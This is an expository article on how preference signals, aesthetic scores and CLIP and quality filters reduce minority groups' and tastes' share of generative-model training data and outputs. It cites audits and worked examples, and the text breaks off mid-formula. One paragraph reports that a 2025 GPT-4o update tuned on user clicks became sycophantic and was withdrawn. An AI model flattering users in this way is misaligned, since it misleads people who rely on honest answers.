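# Representation of minority groups in generative models curated by preference

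## Preference signals, minority tastes and what one round of selection does

A generative model, such as a chatbot or image generator, learns the patterns in a large collection of text, images or other material and then produces new material of the same kind. Developers usually filter the data before training. Once the model can imitate the data, they usually ask people which of two outputs they prefer, adjust the model to produce more of the preferred kind, and train later models partly on outputs that people chose to keep. Choosing what a model learns from in any of these ways is called curation.

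Much curation relies on preference signals, which are records of what people like or software predictions of what they will like. A signal that pools many people's preferences can obscure the less common ones. A minority taste is a preference that a smaller share of users hold. Those users need not belong to a demographic minority; they may, for example, prefer abstract paintings to landscapes.

### Where preference enters

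Preference can enter before training starts, through the choice of data. For the image generator described in *WeLM-Image* (2026), Tencent's WeChat Vision group started with about 5 billion images and kept about 0.6 billion. Most of the filters have little to do with taste: they remove blurred, duplicated, low-resolution or sexually explicit pictures. But the group also scores images for aesthetics, using a model fitted to pairwise judgements by people or by other models, and uses the scores when assembling training mixtures. Other developers use aesthetic scores directly to decide which images to discard. The developers of *Intern Lumina U2* (2026) used a vision-language model, which takes in both pictures and text, to grade every image from 0 to 100 on composition, colour and artistic expression. They kept the top 70 per cent of the images that had passed earlier checks.

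Once a model can produce outputs, developers collect comparisons, in which a labeller sees two outputs for the same prompt and picks one. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey of image generators, gives the usual reason for this format, which is that people's judgements are often more reliable when they compare two images than when they score one. Some developers now do without labellers. According to the *Ovis-Image Technical Report* (2025), several scoring models jointly decide which image of a pair wins.

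Those scoring models are mostly reward models, which predict human preference and return one number for an output. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard way to build one, which is to collect labellers' choices and then adjust the model until its numbers make those choices as probable as possible. HPSv3, a reward model for images, learned in this way from 1.17 million pairwise rankings. *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* (2026) rejects HPSv3 as a main training signal because it tends to favour attractive images that do not match the request. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) notes that developers use reward models to evaluate outputs, filter images and fine-tune generators, so the taste of one pool of raters can enter the same model several times.

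In the next stage, tuning, the generator produces outputs, a reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. WeLM-Image's developers tuned it with four rewards, one of them for aesthetics, and gave aesthetics more weight on portrait prompts. Direct preference optimization, introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, skips the separate reward model and tunes the generator directly on the preference comparisons.

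Ordinary users supply signals too. In April 2025 OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users to the rewards used to train an update of GPT-4o. The updated model was noticeably sycophantic, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem partly to the clicks, since user feedback can favour agreeable answers. The size of their contribution is unknown because OpenAI had made several changes at once.

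Finally, outputs that users keep can become training data for later models. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, note that people contribute to this by selecting, rating, editing and reposting outputs, often without any thought of training a model. The best-documented case is Midjourney, a commercial image generator that ran through the chat service Discord. *Iteratively Prompting Multimodal LLMs to Reproduce Natural and AI-Generated Images* (2024) describes how a user typed a prompt, received four images, and could then upscale the preferred ones (request them at higher resolution). Sun, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *JourneyDB*, downloaded publicly posted images from Discord and assembled a dataset of 4,692,751 images with 1,730,639 distinct prompts. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative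 Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, base their model of user curation on this routine, in which four images appear, the user upscales one, and only that one enters the dataset. However, JourneyDB holds about 2.7 images for each distinct prompt, so people evidently upscaled more than one image or ran the same prompt again.

JourneyDB began as a benchmark for image understanding, but developers have since used it to train image generators. *Diffusion-Sharpening* (2025), a paper on fine-tuning image generators, lists it among its datasets. *Fine-T2I* (2026) presents a more recent dataset for fine-tuning. Its compilers generated images, dropped every one with an aesthetic score of 5.5 or less, and then checked whether the rest matched their prompts. The two steps removed about 70 per cent of the images. Four months later, *SeFi-Image* (2026) reported a new generator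 trained partly on the remaining images.

Little is known about who the curators are. Ferbach and colleagues cite an earlier collection of rated AI images whose raters, according to its documentation, came mostly from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. They think JourneyDB likely has a similar bias, but they offer no measurement.

### Who appears, and whose taste decides

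In this setting, "representation" can mean depiction (which people and cultures appear in the outputs) or influence (whose preferences decide what the outputs are), and the two are easy to confuse. Influence applies even to outputs that depict no one, such as landscapes, because they still satisfy someone's taste.

A group can be depicted often but have little influence over which images are selected. LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets, released an aesthetic score that developers have widely used to select training images. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) audited the score in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, searching the captions of the top-scored images for words that name social groups. "Woman" or "women" appeared most often, in 15,706 captions, and was also the term that most raised an image's chance of reaching the top set. But the score follows other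 people's taste rather than women's. LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, built the predictor alone and decided how to weight its sources by what he called his "subjective taste". Two of its three sources of ratings were groups of 294 and 18 AI enthusiasts, and the third was a website for photography competitions.

It would be odd to call this good representation of women, or to think that more pictures of women would improve it. The available documentation doesn't break down the raters by sex, so the audit can't show how much say women had. It does show that this can't be inferred from the number of women in the pictures.

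The distinction also matters for remedies. The WeLM-Image developers set a quota of images for each concept in a large visual vocabulary, so that common subjects do not crowd out rare ones. This changes what appears in the training data without giving anyone more say over which pictures of a rare subject count as good.

### One selection, worked through

Suppose an image generator responds to a certain prompt in one of two styles. Style A makes up 80 per cent of its outputs and style B 20 per cent. A user sees K outputs, the candidate set, and keeps one.

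The theoretical work on curation mostly answers with Bradley-Terry choice. Each output has a reward r, a number for how much the user likes it, and the probability that the user picks output k is

exp(r_k) / [exp(r_1) + exp(r_2) + … + exp(r_K)],

where exp(r) stands for e, about 2.718, raised to the power r. Outputs with equal rewards have equal chances. Better outputs win more often, though not always. Strictly speaking the name belongs to the case of two candidates, and Wei and colleagues call the general version K-way Luce choice.

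The probabilities depend only on differences in reward, so adding ten to every reward leaves them unchanged. With two candidates, a difference of 1 means that the one with the higher reward wins 73.1 per cent of the time. The size of a reward gap therefore reflects how consistently people choose, and is weak evidence of how deeply they care.

Suppose style B makes up a fifth of the model's outputs and its reward is 1 below that of style A. With K = 2, both candidates are in style B in 4 per cent of cases, so the kept image is too. In another 32 per cent the user sees one of each and picks B 26.9 per cent of the time, which adds 8.6 percentage points. One round of selection therefore cuts style B's share from 20 per cent to about 12.6 per cent. With K = 4, the share falls to 10.1 per cent.

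As K grows, luck in the make-up of the candidate set matters less and less. A very large set is almost exactly 80 per cent A and 20 per cent B, and each A carries e times the weight of each B. The share of B among the kept outputs is then

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 2.718) = 0.084,

or 8.4 per cent. Ferbach and colleagues prove the general result: in the limit of large K, selection multiplies the probability of every output by exp(r) and rescales the products so that they sum to one. This operation is the exponential tilt. For smaller K they derive an exact multiplier, which always lies between 0 and K. Selection from two candidates can therefore never more than double an output's probability, and this is why they regard a small candidate set as a brake.

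A rare style loses a larger fraction of its share to the tilt than a common one does. The tilt divides the odds of B against A by e, whatever B's starting share. If style B starts at 20 per cent, it loses 58 per cent of its share. If it starts at 80 per cent with the same lower reward, it falls to 59.5 per cent, a loss of about a quarter.

The discussion so far has assumed that all users have the same taste. Real users differ, and one way to model this is to treat disagreement as noise. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) does so with a random term that covers both a rater's own inconsistency and differences of taste between raters. Such a term can hide a minority with a firm preference. Style B wins 26.9 per cent of its contests with A whether every user leans mildly toward A, or 73.1 per cent of users always pick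 A and the rest always pick B. A reward model fitted to the pooled comparisons gives a reward gap of 1 in both cases.

A larger candidate set helps a minority whose members choose for themselves, but hurts it when a single pooled reward is used to choose for everyone. With two candidates, style B's share is 12.6 per cent under either method. With four, it is 16.0 per cent when users with firm tastes choose for themselves and 10.1 per cent under the pooled reward. With a very large set, the share rises to 26.9 per cent when these users choose, because those who prefer B can always find an example of it, and falls to 8.4 per cent under the pooled reward.

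Tuning leads back to the same formula. Developers usually ask for a high average reward minus a penalty, and the penalty is beta times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the tuned model and the starting model. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another: it is the average, over the first distribution's outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. The best possible tuned model has a simple form, which Rafailov and colleagues take over from earlier work:

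tuned probability = starting probability × exp(r / beta), rescaled to sum to one.

The objective equals a constant minus beta times the KL divergence between the tuned model and the distribution on the right-hand side. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the objective reaches its maximum only when the tuned model equals that distribution.

At beta = 1 this is the exponential tilt, and style B ends at 8.4 per cent of outputs. Its share falls to 3.3 per cent at beta = 0.5 and to about one output in 88,000 at beta = 0.1. Rafailov and colleagues name preserving diversity as one purpose of the penalty, and no positive beta removes style B altogether, though a small beta can make it very rare. Real training only approximates this optimum, so the figures indicate the direction of the effect and are not forecasts. Language models trained this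 way can show preference collapse, in which the majority's answer appears far more often than the majority's share warrants. Repeated selection from large candidate sets has much the same effect as lowering beta.

### Measuring what selection has done

Researchers track these effects with several measures, and each of them misses something. The table applies three of them to the worked example.

| Candidate set | Output share of style B | Entropy | Pointwise mutual information, style B and selection |
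|---|---|---|---|
| Before selection | 20.0% | 0.50 | – |
| K = 2 | 12.6% | 0.38 | −0.46 |
| K = 4 | 10.1% | 0.33 | −0.68 |
| Very large K | 8.4% | 0.29 | −0.86 |

Output share is the fraction of outputs that belong to a given style, category or depicted group. It is easy to interpret, but a fall in share is not always a fault. Rafailov and colleagues observe that if half of all people hold a misconception, nobody wants a model to assert it in half of its answers on the subject. This is a good reason to let selection suppress errors, but a much weaker reason to let it suppress tastes, which usually aren't right or wrong.

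Entropy measures how evenly outputs are spread over a set of categories. For shares p_1, p_2 and so on, it is the sum of −p × ln(p). It is zero when every output falls into one category, and with n categories it reaches its maximum, ln(n), when all are equally common. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, compute it for generators of small photographs in ten classes, where the maximum is 2.30. They also report the KL divergence from an even spread, but this adds no information because it equals 2.30 minus the entropy. But entropy ignores which category is which. If styles A and B exchanged unequal shares, it would stay the same, even though people who prefer one style would see less of it and people who prefer the other would see more.

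Pointwise mutual information compares how often two things occur together with how often they would by chance. For a caption term and a filter, it is the logarithm of the term's frequency among the retained images divided by its frequency among all images. At zero, the filter has no effect on the term's frequency, and a negative value means it removes a disproportionate share of images with that term. Taylor and colleagues use the measure in their audit of the LAION score and warn readers to look at absolute counts as well. The search terms for "white" and for "Latino" and its variants both scored −0.95, but the first occurred in 9,617 captions of the top-scored set and the second in 26.

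Unlike these measures, satisfaction by group measures how content people are with the outputs. It is the average reward of the outputs under the group's own reward function, and Falahati and colleagues compute it for each taste in their model. Suppose that people who prefer style B give it a reward of 1 and style A a reward of 0. When B's share falls from 20 to 8.4 per cent, their satisfaction falls from 0.20 to 0.084. If they instead give style A a reward of 0.9, the same change in outputs lowers their satisfaction only from 0.92 to 0.91. A large loss of share can therefore be a small or a severe loss to the group, and the outputs alone are not enough to tell which.

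Satisfaction is harder to compare between groups than within one. Choices reveal only differences in reward, so the zero point of each group's scale is arbitrary. A score of 0.9 for the majority and 0.6 for the minority does not by itself show that the minority is less satisfied. Changes in one group's score are easier to interpret because the arbitrary zero cancels out.

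## Filters on training images: the LAION-Aesthetics score and the CLIP score

For open datasets, two automatic scores have strongly influenced which web images a generator learns from. The LAION-Aesthetics score predicts how much people would like a picture, so it is a preference signal. The CLIP score measures how well a picture matches its caption, not how much people would like it. Filtering by either score removes pictures of some groups more often than pictures of others.

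### How the aesthetic score works

LAION-5B, the collection behind the aesthetic dataset, holds 5.86 billion image links, each paired with a caption. The captions are the alternative text that websites supply for screen readers and search engines. Stability AI trained the earliest versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion on the higher-scoring part of this collection. Taylor and colleagues note that developers have since become wary of disclosing their training data, so the score's role in current generators is hard to establish.

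OpenAI's CLIP model first converts the image into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises its content. A small neural network then uses the embedding to predict a rating from 1 to 10. LAION's founder, Schuhmann, trained this network on the three sets of rated images mentioned earlier. About 60 per cent of the images came from the photography competition website and had an average of 210 ratings each. The two groups of AI enthusiasts rated the rest, but gave fewer than 1.5 ratings per image on average, so for these images the network usually learned from one person's opinion. In the larger group, the 50 most active members gave 87.4 per cent of the ratings.

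For the photographs, the network learned to predict the average rating, which can be the same for a picture that everyone found unremarkable and for one that half of the voters loved and half hated. The researchers who compiled the photographs had kept the full spread of votes, which the average discards, and found that the pictures that divided voters most tended to be unconventional. Schuhmann's training data also mixed two kinds of rating, since competition voters had judged each photograph against a set theme, while the enthusiasts had rated each image on its own.

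LAION published the scored images in several sets. The set with a minimum score of 4.5 has about 1.2 billion images with English captions, while the set with a minimum of 6.5 has about 625,000, or roughly one in 1,900 of the larger set. Researchers often fine-tune generators on the smaller set and treat 6.5 as the mark of a high-quality image, so Taylor and colleagues used 6.5 as the main threshold in their audit.

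### What scores above 6.5

The caption search that found 15,706 mentions of women among images scoring above 6.5 found very few mentions of LGBTQ+ people. Counting singular and plural forms together, "gay" occurs in 102 captions, "lesbian" in 20, "transgender" in nine, "bisexual" in two and "non-binary" in none. LGBTQ+ terms are rarer above 6.5 than chance would predict from the scored collection as a whole, so the rarity of these terms in web captions does not fully explain the low counts. Mentions of men, Jews and Muslims are also rarer than chance would predict, while mentions of Hindus, Buddhists and Christians are more common.

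Captions are a rough guide to what a picture shows. Taylor and colleagues point out that people seldom mention whiteness when describing a white person, so the low figures for "Caucasian" and "European" may be weak evidence of how the predictor scores pictures of white people. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, checked captions from a similar web collection by hand and found that "white" and "black" mostly described clothes. Many of the high-scoring captions containing "white" may therefore also be describing clothes.

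Art collections allow a cleaner test, because curators have recorded what each work is and where it comes from. Taylor and colleagues rated 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, and only 177 reached a score of 6.5. The table gives their results for eight of the museum's 19 departments.

| Department | Images | Median score | Images at 6.5 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 35 |
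| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 60 |
| The American Wing | 12,292 | 4.86 | 49 |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 |
| Medieval Art | 6,887 | 4.70 | 0 |
| Egyptian Art | 13,269 | 4.65 | 0 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 0 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 0 |

Taylor and colleagues describe this as an "imperial gaze", a way of judging all art by white, Western taste. The table supports them only in part. Greek and Roman art, which Western critics have admired for centuries, has the lowest median, and medieval art has no work above 6.5 either. The medium seems to explain much of the difference in scores. Of the 177 successful works, 72 are oil paintings and 60 are Japanese woodblock prints, and the printmakers Hokusai and Hiroshige made 55 of the works. The score favours flat, realistic pictures over photographs of bowls, statues and armour.

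The effect on cultures is still harmful, because a museum represents some traditions mainly through objects, and a filter that gives low scores to objects will remove most of what the museum holds from those traditions. Separating the effect of medium from that of culture would require comparing works in the same medium, such as Islamic miniature paintings and European paintings, and Taylor and colleagues report no such comparison. The results also depend on the cut-off. At 4.5, more than half of the Islamic and Egyptian images would pass, but more than half of the Greek and Roman ones would still fail.

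The third test held culture roughly constant by using 81,444 works from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of mostly Western art. Cityscapes, portraits and landscapes make up 39 per cent of the collection but 73 per cent of the works that scored 6.5 or above. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings reached 6. Edouard Cortès had 208 of 214 works at 6.5 or above, and Antoine Blanchard had 168 of 170. Both painted French cityscapes, and they may account for most of the 539 cityscapes that scored this high. Only one of Picasso's 762 works reached 6.5, and none of Dalí's or Warhol's did.

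A developer who applied the 6.5 cut-off to WikiArt would remove every abstract painting. This is the clearest evidence in the audit that the filter can exclude a minority taste, and counting the people in the pictures would not reveal it.

### Pictures of women and the tastes of women

Taylor and colleagues link the high scores of pictures of women to the "male gaze". They draw on the critic John Berger, who argued that Western artists painted women to please a viewer they assumed was a man. On this account, a filter can favour pictures of women because it follows men's taste.

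To see how that could happen, suppose a collection holds 1,000 pictures: 100 glamour portraits of women, 200 pictures of women at work, and 700 pictures without women. A filter keeps 90 of the portraits, ten of the pictures of women at work, and 100 of the others. Women now appear in half of the pictures, up from 30 per cent, but pictures of women at work have fallen from 20 per cent of the collection to 5 per cent. If most women would have chosen the pictures of women at work, the filtered collection serves them less well even though it shows women more often.

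It is not known whether the LAION score behaves like this. One man's taste did shape the predictor, as the male-gaze reading requires, but a caption that contains "woman" doesn't show how the picture presents her. Another possible explanation is that the predictor gives high scores to portraits of all kinds. If web captions for portraits mention women more often than men, the score would favour images with women in the caption even if the raters had no special interest in women. Having separate panels of women and men rate the same images, from above and below the cut-off, could answer the question.

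### How the CLIP score works

Web captions are often useless for training. Hong and colleagues cite a survey of the million most popular websites in which 22.1 per cent of home-page images had no alternative text, and 10.9 per cent of those that did had text like "blank". Developers can use the CLIP score to discard such image-text pairs without human labour.

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and English texts. Training moves the embedding of each image towards that of its own text and away from those of other texts. To score a new pair, a developer computes the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, which is

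(u · v) / (|u| × |v|),

where u is the image's embedding, v is the caption's, and the dot stands for multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. The result is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Even good pairs score far below 1. LAION set its cut-off at 0.3 for one dataset and 0.28 for the English part of another. The researchers behind DataComp, a public competition in dataset design, kept the top 30 per cent of their pairs, which put the cut-off at 0.243 for one version of CLIP.

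Hong and colleagues repeated the DataComp procedure on 12.8 million pairs from CommonPool, the competition's unfiltered collection, and compared pass rates, the percentage of pairs kept. CommonPool has no information about the people in its pictures, so they used several proxies. They searched captions for identity terms. They ran Amazon's face-analysis software on 100,000 images and used its guesses of sex and age for the about 11,000 images with exactly one face. For race, they matched the CLIP embeddings of those faces to the most similar faces in a research database of 597 people who had stated their own race and gender. For region, they used the caption's language, the web address's country code and the server's location.

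All of these proxies are prone to error, and they can give conflicting results. Captions that contain "woman" or "women" passed 61 per cent of the time, twice the overall rate. Yet pictures with a face that the software labelled female passed less often than those with a face labelled male. The likely reason is that a caption that mentions a woman is an English description of the picture, and such captions score higher. The caption search therefore covers well-described pictures of women, while the face analysis covers pictures of women in general.

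### Who and what the CLIP filter removes

Terms for LGBTQ+ people had much lower pass rates than the other identity terms. Earlier researchers had found a similar pattern in filters that target offensive text, although nobody trained CLIP to detect offence. Among pictures of young faces, those labelled female were more numerous and more likely to pass, while above the age of 20 this was true of those labelled male.

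The filter also passed captions with "queen" or "girl" more often when they referred to women, and captions with "technology" or "career" more often when they referred to men. Hong and colleagues conclude that the score partly measures how closely an image-caption pair fits a stereotype.

Pass rates varied widely by language. English captions made up 35.5 per cent of a sample of 100,000, and 48 per cent of them passed. If the sample as a whole passed at the usual 30 per cent, English rose to about 57 per cent of the captions that remained, and only about 20 per cent of captions in other languages passed. Spanish, Dutch, French and other Western languages had the next highest pass rates. Pictures from websites with Western country codes also passed more often. When Hong and colleagues looked at English captions alone, the gap between regions narrowed and some non-Western regions did well,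 so language accounts for part of the regional bias.

Stock-photo agencies had the highest pass rate of any type of website, 20 percentage points above the next category. American and British news sites had higher pass rates than those of other countries. One online marketplace where teachers sell worksheets was also near the top. Businesses that sell pictures have good reason to describe them accurately, so their pictures pass a filter for accurate captions and are often kept for training without a licence for that use.

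A low pass rate does not prove that CLIP discriminates against a group. The group's pictures may come from websites with poor captions, in which case an unbiased filter would also remove more of them. Hong and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the disparity matters whatever its cause, because a model trained on the filtered data will have fewer examples of the group.

### How unequal removal enlarges an imbalance

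Suppose 900 pictures show a majority group and 100 show a minority. A filter that keeps 30 per cent of the majority's pictures and 20 per cent of the minority's leaves 270 and 20, so the minority's share falls from 10 to 6.9 per cent. A second filter with the same pass rates leaves 81 and four, and the share falls to 4.7 per cent. Each filter multiplies the ratio of minority to majority pictures by the ratio of their pass rates, here two-thirds. Several mild filters in a row can therefore reduce a minority's share as much as one severe filter.

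Hong and colleagues use the term "exclusion amplification" for cases where the group with fewer pictures also has the lower pass rate. In their face data, pictures labelled male outnumbered those labelled female by 42.1 per cent before filtering and 63.9 per cent afterwards, so the female share fell from 41.3 to 37.9 per cent. A difference of only 3.8 percentage points in pass rates caused this change.

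Filtering doesn't always amplify an existing imbalance. In the race data, about two-thirds of the faces matched white people in the reference database, but these faces passed the filter less often than faces matched to Black or Latino people. Faces matched to Asian people passed least often. The filter thus slightly reduced the lead of white faces over Black and Latino faces and increased their lead over Asian faces.

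Some evidence suggests that such changes in data affect the trained model. *FineVision* (2025), a paper on open training data for models that handle images and text, cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers kept only the pairs with English text. The resulting model scored higher on Western-centred benchmarks, which taken alone would make the filter look like an improvement, but it had a poorer understanding of other cultures and served under-represented socioeconomic groups less well.

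### The same question for text

Language models also learn from filtered web pages, and researchers have studied those filters for longer. An early case was C4, a large collection of English web text. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge et al., 2021) reports that C4's compilers dropped pages with fewer than five sentences, pages that software could not identify as English with 99 per cent confidence, and pages containing any word from a list of obscene terms. Because the word filter ignores context, it can remove sex education along with pornography.

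The word list removed about 8 per cent of all documents, but 37 per cent of those that a dialect classifier had labelled as African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar that many African Americans speak (calculated from figures in Deas, Vente and colleagues, *Data Caricatures*, 2025).

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) compared four filters, including the same list, which still had an uneven effect. The list flagged 76.8 per cent of sentences that mention transgender people and 48.5 per cent of those that mention cisgender people. For women and men the figures were 61.4 and 47.3 per cent. The sample held only sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so these are not removal rates for web text as a whole. The other three filters flagged transgender mentions no more often than cisgender ones, so the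 paper's figures don't support its conclusion that all the filters flag marginalised groups too often.

Unlike word lists, quality classifiers learn from examples. A developer trains the classifier to tell a reference set of good writing, such as Wikipedia, from random web pages, and it then scores new pages by their resemblance to the reference set. OpenAI used such a filter for GPT-3. According to Hong and colleagues, Gururangan and colleagues tested it in 2022 on writing from schools and found that it favoured writing from larger, wealthier and more urban schools. The choice of reference set decides whose writing counts as good, much as the choice of raters shapes the aesthetic score.

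Word lists and quality classifiers can have opposite effects. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) ran seven filters on web pages that mention people with an entry in Wikidata, a public database, and recorded the percentage of mentions each filter removed. "Post-colonial" in the table covers both people from former colonies and minorities such as African Americans.

| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
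|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of obscene words | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Toxicity classifier (FastText) | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Quality classifier, Wikipedia as reference | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Quality classifier, Reddit-linked pages as reference | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The filters against harmful text removed mentions of women at higher rates, while the quality classifiers removed mentions of men at higher rates. The quality classifiers removed much more, so they had the larger effect on the overall balance. With the last filter in the table, women's share of mentions rises from 21.5 to about 24.7 per cent. The study covers only people prominent enough for a database entry, so it cannot show how the filters affect writing by or about anyone else.

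Comparing dialects is a better test of whose writing filters keep. Deas and colleagues ran 16 recent filters on web documents that their classifier had labelled as either African American Language or White Mainstream English. Thirteen of the filters gave lower average scores to the African American Language documents. Surprisingly, given how formal Wikipedia is, two of the three exceptions included it in their reference sets.

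This result needs caution because the filters may have been marking down junk pages as well as dialect. The dialect classifier was trained on Twitter posts, and it mistakes lists of search terms and rappers' names for dialect. When speakers of African American Language read C4 texts that the classifier had given a probability of at least 0.9, they found features of the dialect in only 23 per cent. Length may also have affected the filters' scores, since the African American documents were about a third shorter on average. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes a quality classifier that had learned to associate quality with length, although it favoured shorter texts.

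There is less evidence for other languages. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reports that extending an English classifier to more languages adds no regional or cultural bias, provided that the English classifier and the embeddings are unbiased. The results for English suggest that developers can't assume this condition holds.

### The case for filtering

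Some filtering is still useful, because much of the web is spam, broken text or pictures with meaningless captions, and removing it produces better models. The best baseline method in the DataComp researchers' comparison included the CLIP filter. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* attributes the benefit of quality classifiers to the bad text they remove, and finds that the text they keep does not much resemble the reference set. If so, a developer could loosen the cut-off and still get much of the benefit, while losing less of the unusual but sound material near the boundary.

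Filtering can also protect the groups it under-represents. The word list applied to C4 reduced the proportion of offensive and stereotyped text in documents labelled as African American Language. Even after filtering, the readers judged 28.9 per cent of the remaining dialect texts unsuitable for a model to produce and 24.5 per cent likely to reinforce stereotypes. Keeping all such documents to increase the dialect's representation would not have helped its speakers.

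A filter built for one purpose rarely serves another. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's test, the quality classifier based on Wikipedia kept 85 per cent of all sentences and around 90 per cent of those that other filters had flagged as harmful. CommonPool had already been filtered for sexual content, yet Hong and colleagues estimate that about 130 million of its 12.8 billion pairs come from websites in categories such as pornography and violence, and that about 33 million of those would also pass the CLIP filter. Filters for harmful text also flag much that people would keep. Two linguistics students who read 500 sentences for Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues would have kept 88.5 per cent of what the filters flagged, though two annotators are too few to support a general conclusion.

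### Remedies and the risks of inclusion

The simplest proposals are meant to make the effects of filtering visible. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues want developers to publish, with every word list, how often it flags text about different groups. *FineWeb-CLaR* (2026) provides labels for region and cultural topic in a large web collection, so that developers can check its contents before filtering. Coverage of different regions in that collection varies by a factor of more than a hundred.

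Another remedy is to set separate cut-offs. *propella-1* (2026) compares web text in six European languages and concludes that a single quality threshold may be too strict for some and too lenient for others. Like WeLM-Image's quotas, separate thresholds can restore a share of the data without changing who or what judges quality. For example, a quota of African art filled using the LAION score would probably consist of the most photorealistic works.

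Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers replace the general "aesthetic quality" score with measures of describable properties, such as photorealism or closeness to a particular visual tradition. A developer could still select for photorealism, but would have to say so, and users with other tastes could look for another model. The obstacle is that companies compete by claiming to have the best model, and that claim is easier to make with a single score than with a list of styles.

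Including more images of or by a group can also harm its members. Taylor and colleagues warn that using a score that adds more pictures of women to training data may worsen the problem of sexual images made without consent, which mostly target women, though they have not measured this effect. They have firmer evidence about artists. Images that score above 6.5 come disproportionately from websites where independent artists and photographers show or sell their work. These people are well represented in the data but did not agree to be included, and they may lose commissions to the models trained on their work.

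Deas and colleagues similarly warn that collecting more African American Language without its speakers' consent could expose private writing. It could also teach models a caricature, especially since much of the dialect online comes from song lyrics and from advertisements in which companies imitate it. They also cite a 2025 study in which African American users preferred chatbots that replied in White Mainstream English. Those users may well want a model to understand their dialect, which requires examples in the training data, but not to reply in it.

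## What raters are offered to choose from: the Community Alignment dataset

Raters who compare a model's answers can vote only for the answers they are shown. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss, and the model writes four secular replies. A religious rater who would prefer a reply that draws on their faith has to pick the least bad of the four, and the dataset gains another vote for a secular reply. Recruiting more religious raters would only add more such votes.

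In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) give this example and argue that the problem is widespread. They surveyed what people want from chatbots, compared it with what chatbots write, and then built Community Alignment, a preference dataset with more varied candidate responses.

### What people chose and what models wrote

The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each national sample matched the population on age, gender, education and region. Each participant read 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as one for productivity tips, and picked their favourite of four short answers to each. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, wrote all the answers. One of the four was the model's default reply, and the researchers selected the other three so that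 two expressed opposite values and one was balanced.

Most of the requests concerned two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values (religion, family, authority and national pride) to secular-rational values (reason, individual autonomy and openness to social change). The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security and are associated with low trust in outsiders, to self-expression values, such as tolerance, environmental protection and a say in decisions.

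A secular-rational or self-expression choice scored 1, a balanced one 0.5, and a traditional or survival one 0. Each person's score on a dimension was the average over their choices. In every country most people scored near the middle, but many fell clearly into each of the four combinations of values. The countries looked similar, so nationality is a poor predictor of a person's preferences on these requests.

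Zhang and colleagues then had 21 language models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, answer the same requests freely. GPT-4o compared each answer with the balanced one from the survey. On answers whose values the researchers had already labelled, GPT-4o was right 80 to 91 per cent of the time, depending on language and dimension. In English, almost all the models had average scores on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Only 41 per cent of people scored at least as high as the lowest model score on both dimensions. In Hindi, some models' scores moved towards traditional and survival values. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

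The 41 per cent figure leaves out every case in which a participant picked Llama's default answer, so it doesn't mean that the other 59 per cent disliked what models write. Participants picked the default 61 per cent of the time in the United States, 53 in Italy, 51 in France, 45 in Brazil and 35 in India. Zhang and colleagues excluded these choices because the default usually leaned the same way as one of the other answers, which gave that side two candidates out of four. When they put the choices back, people's scores shifted towards self-expression, though a substantial group in each country remained on the survival side.

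The scores for individual people are also noisy. A participant saw about 14 requests on the two dimensions, or roughly seven on each. For a typical American, removing the default picks leaves about three choices per dimension. With so few choices, someone who chose at random would often score far from the middle, so some of the apparent variety among people may be chance. Asking the same people again would show how much of that variety is stable.

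### Why sampling again adds little variety

The evidence about the candidate answers doesn't depend on the survey scores. Zhang and colleagues measured coverage, the percentage of four-answer candidate sets in which at least one answer expresses a given value. When candidates were produced in the usual way, coverage averaged 15 per cent for traditional values and 30 per cent for survival values.

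The usual way to get different answers to the same request is temperature sampling. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. At temperature zero it always takes the most likely token. At temperature one it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, so its answers vary. But they differ mostly in wording. When a user said they were procrastinating and asked to chat, GPT-4o began all four of its answers with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind or what they were putting off.

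Each attempt is also independent of the others, so the model cannot avoid a view that it has already expressed. If a fraction p of its answers to a request are traditional, the chance of finding at least one among K candidates is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

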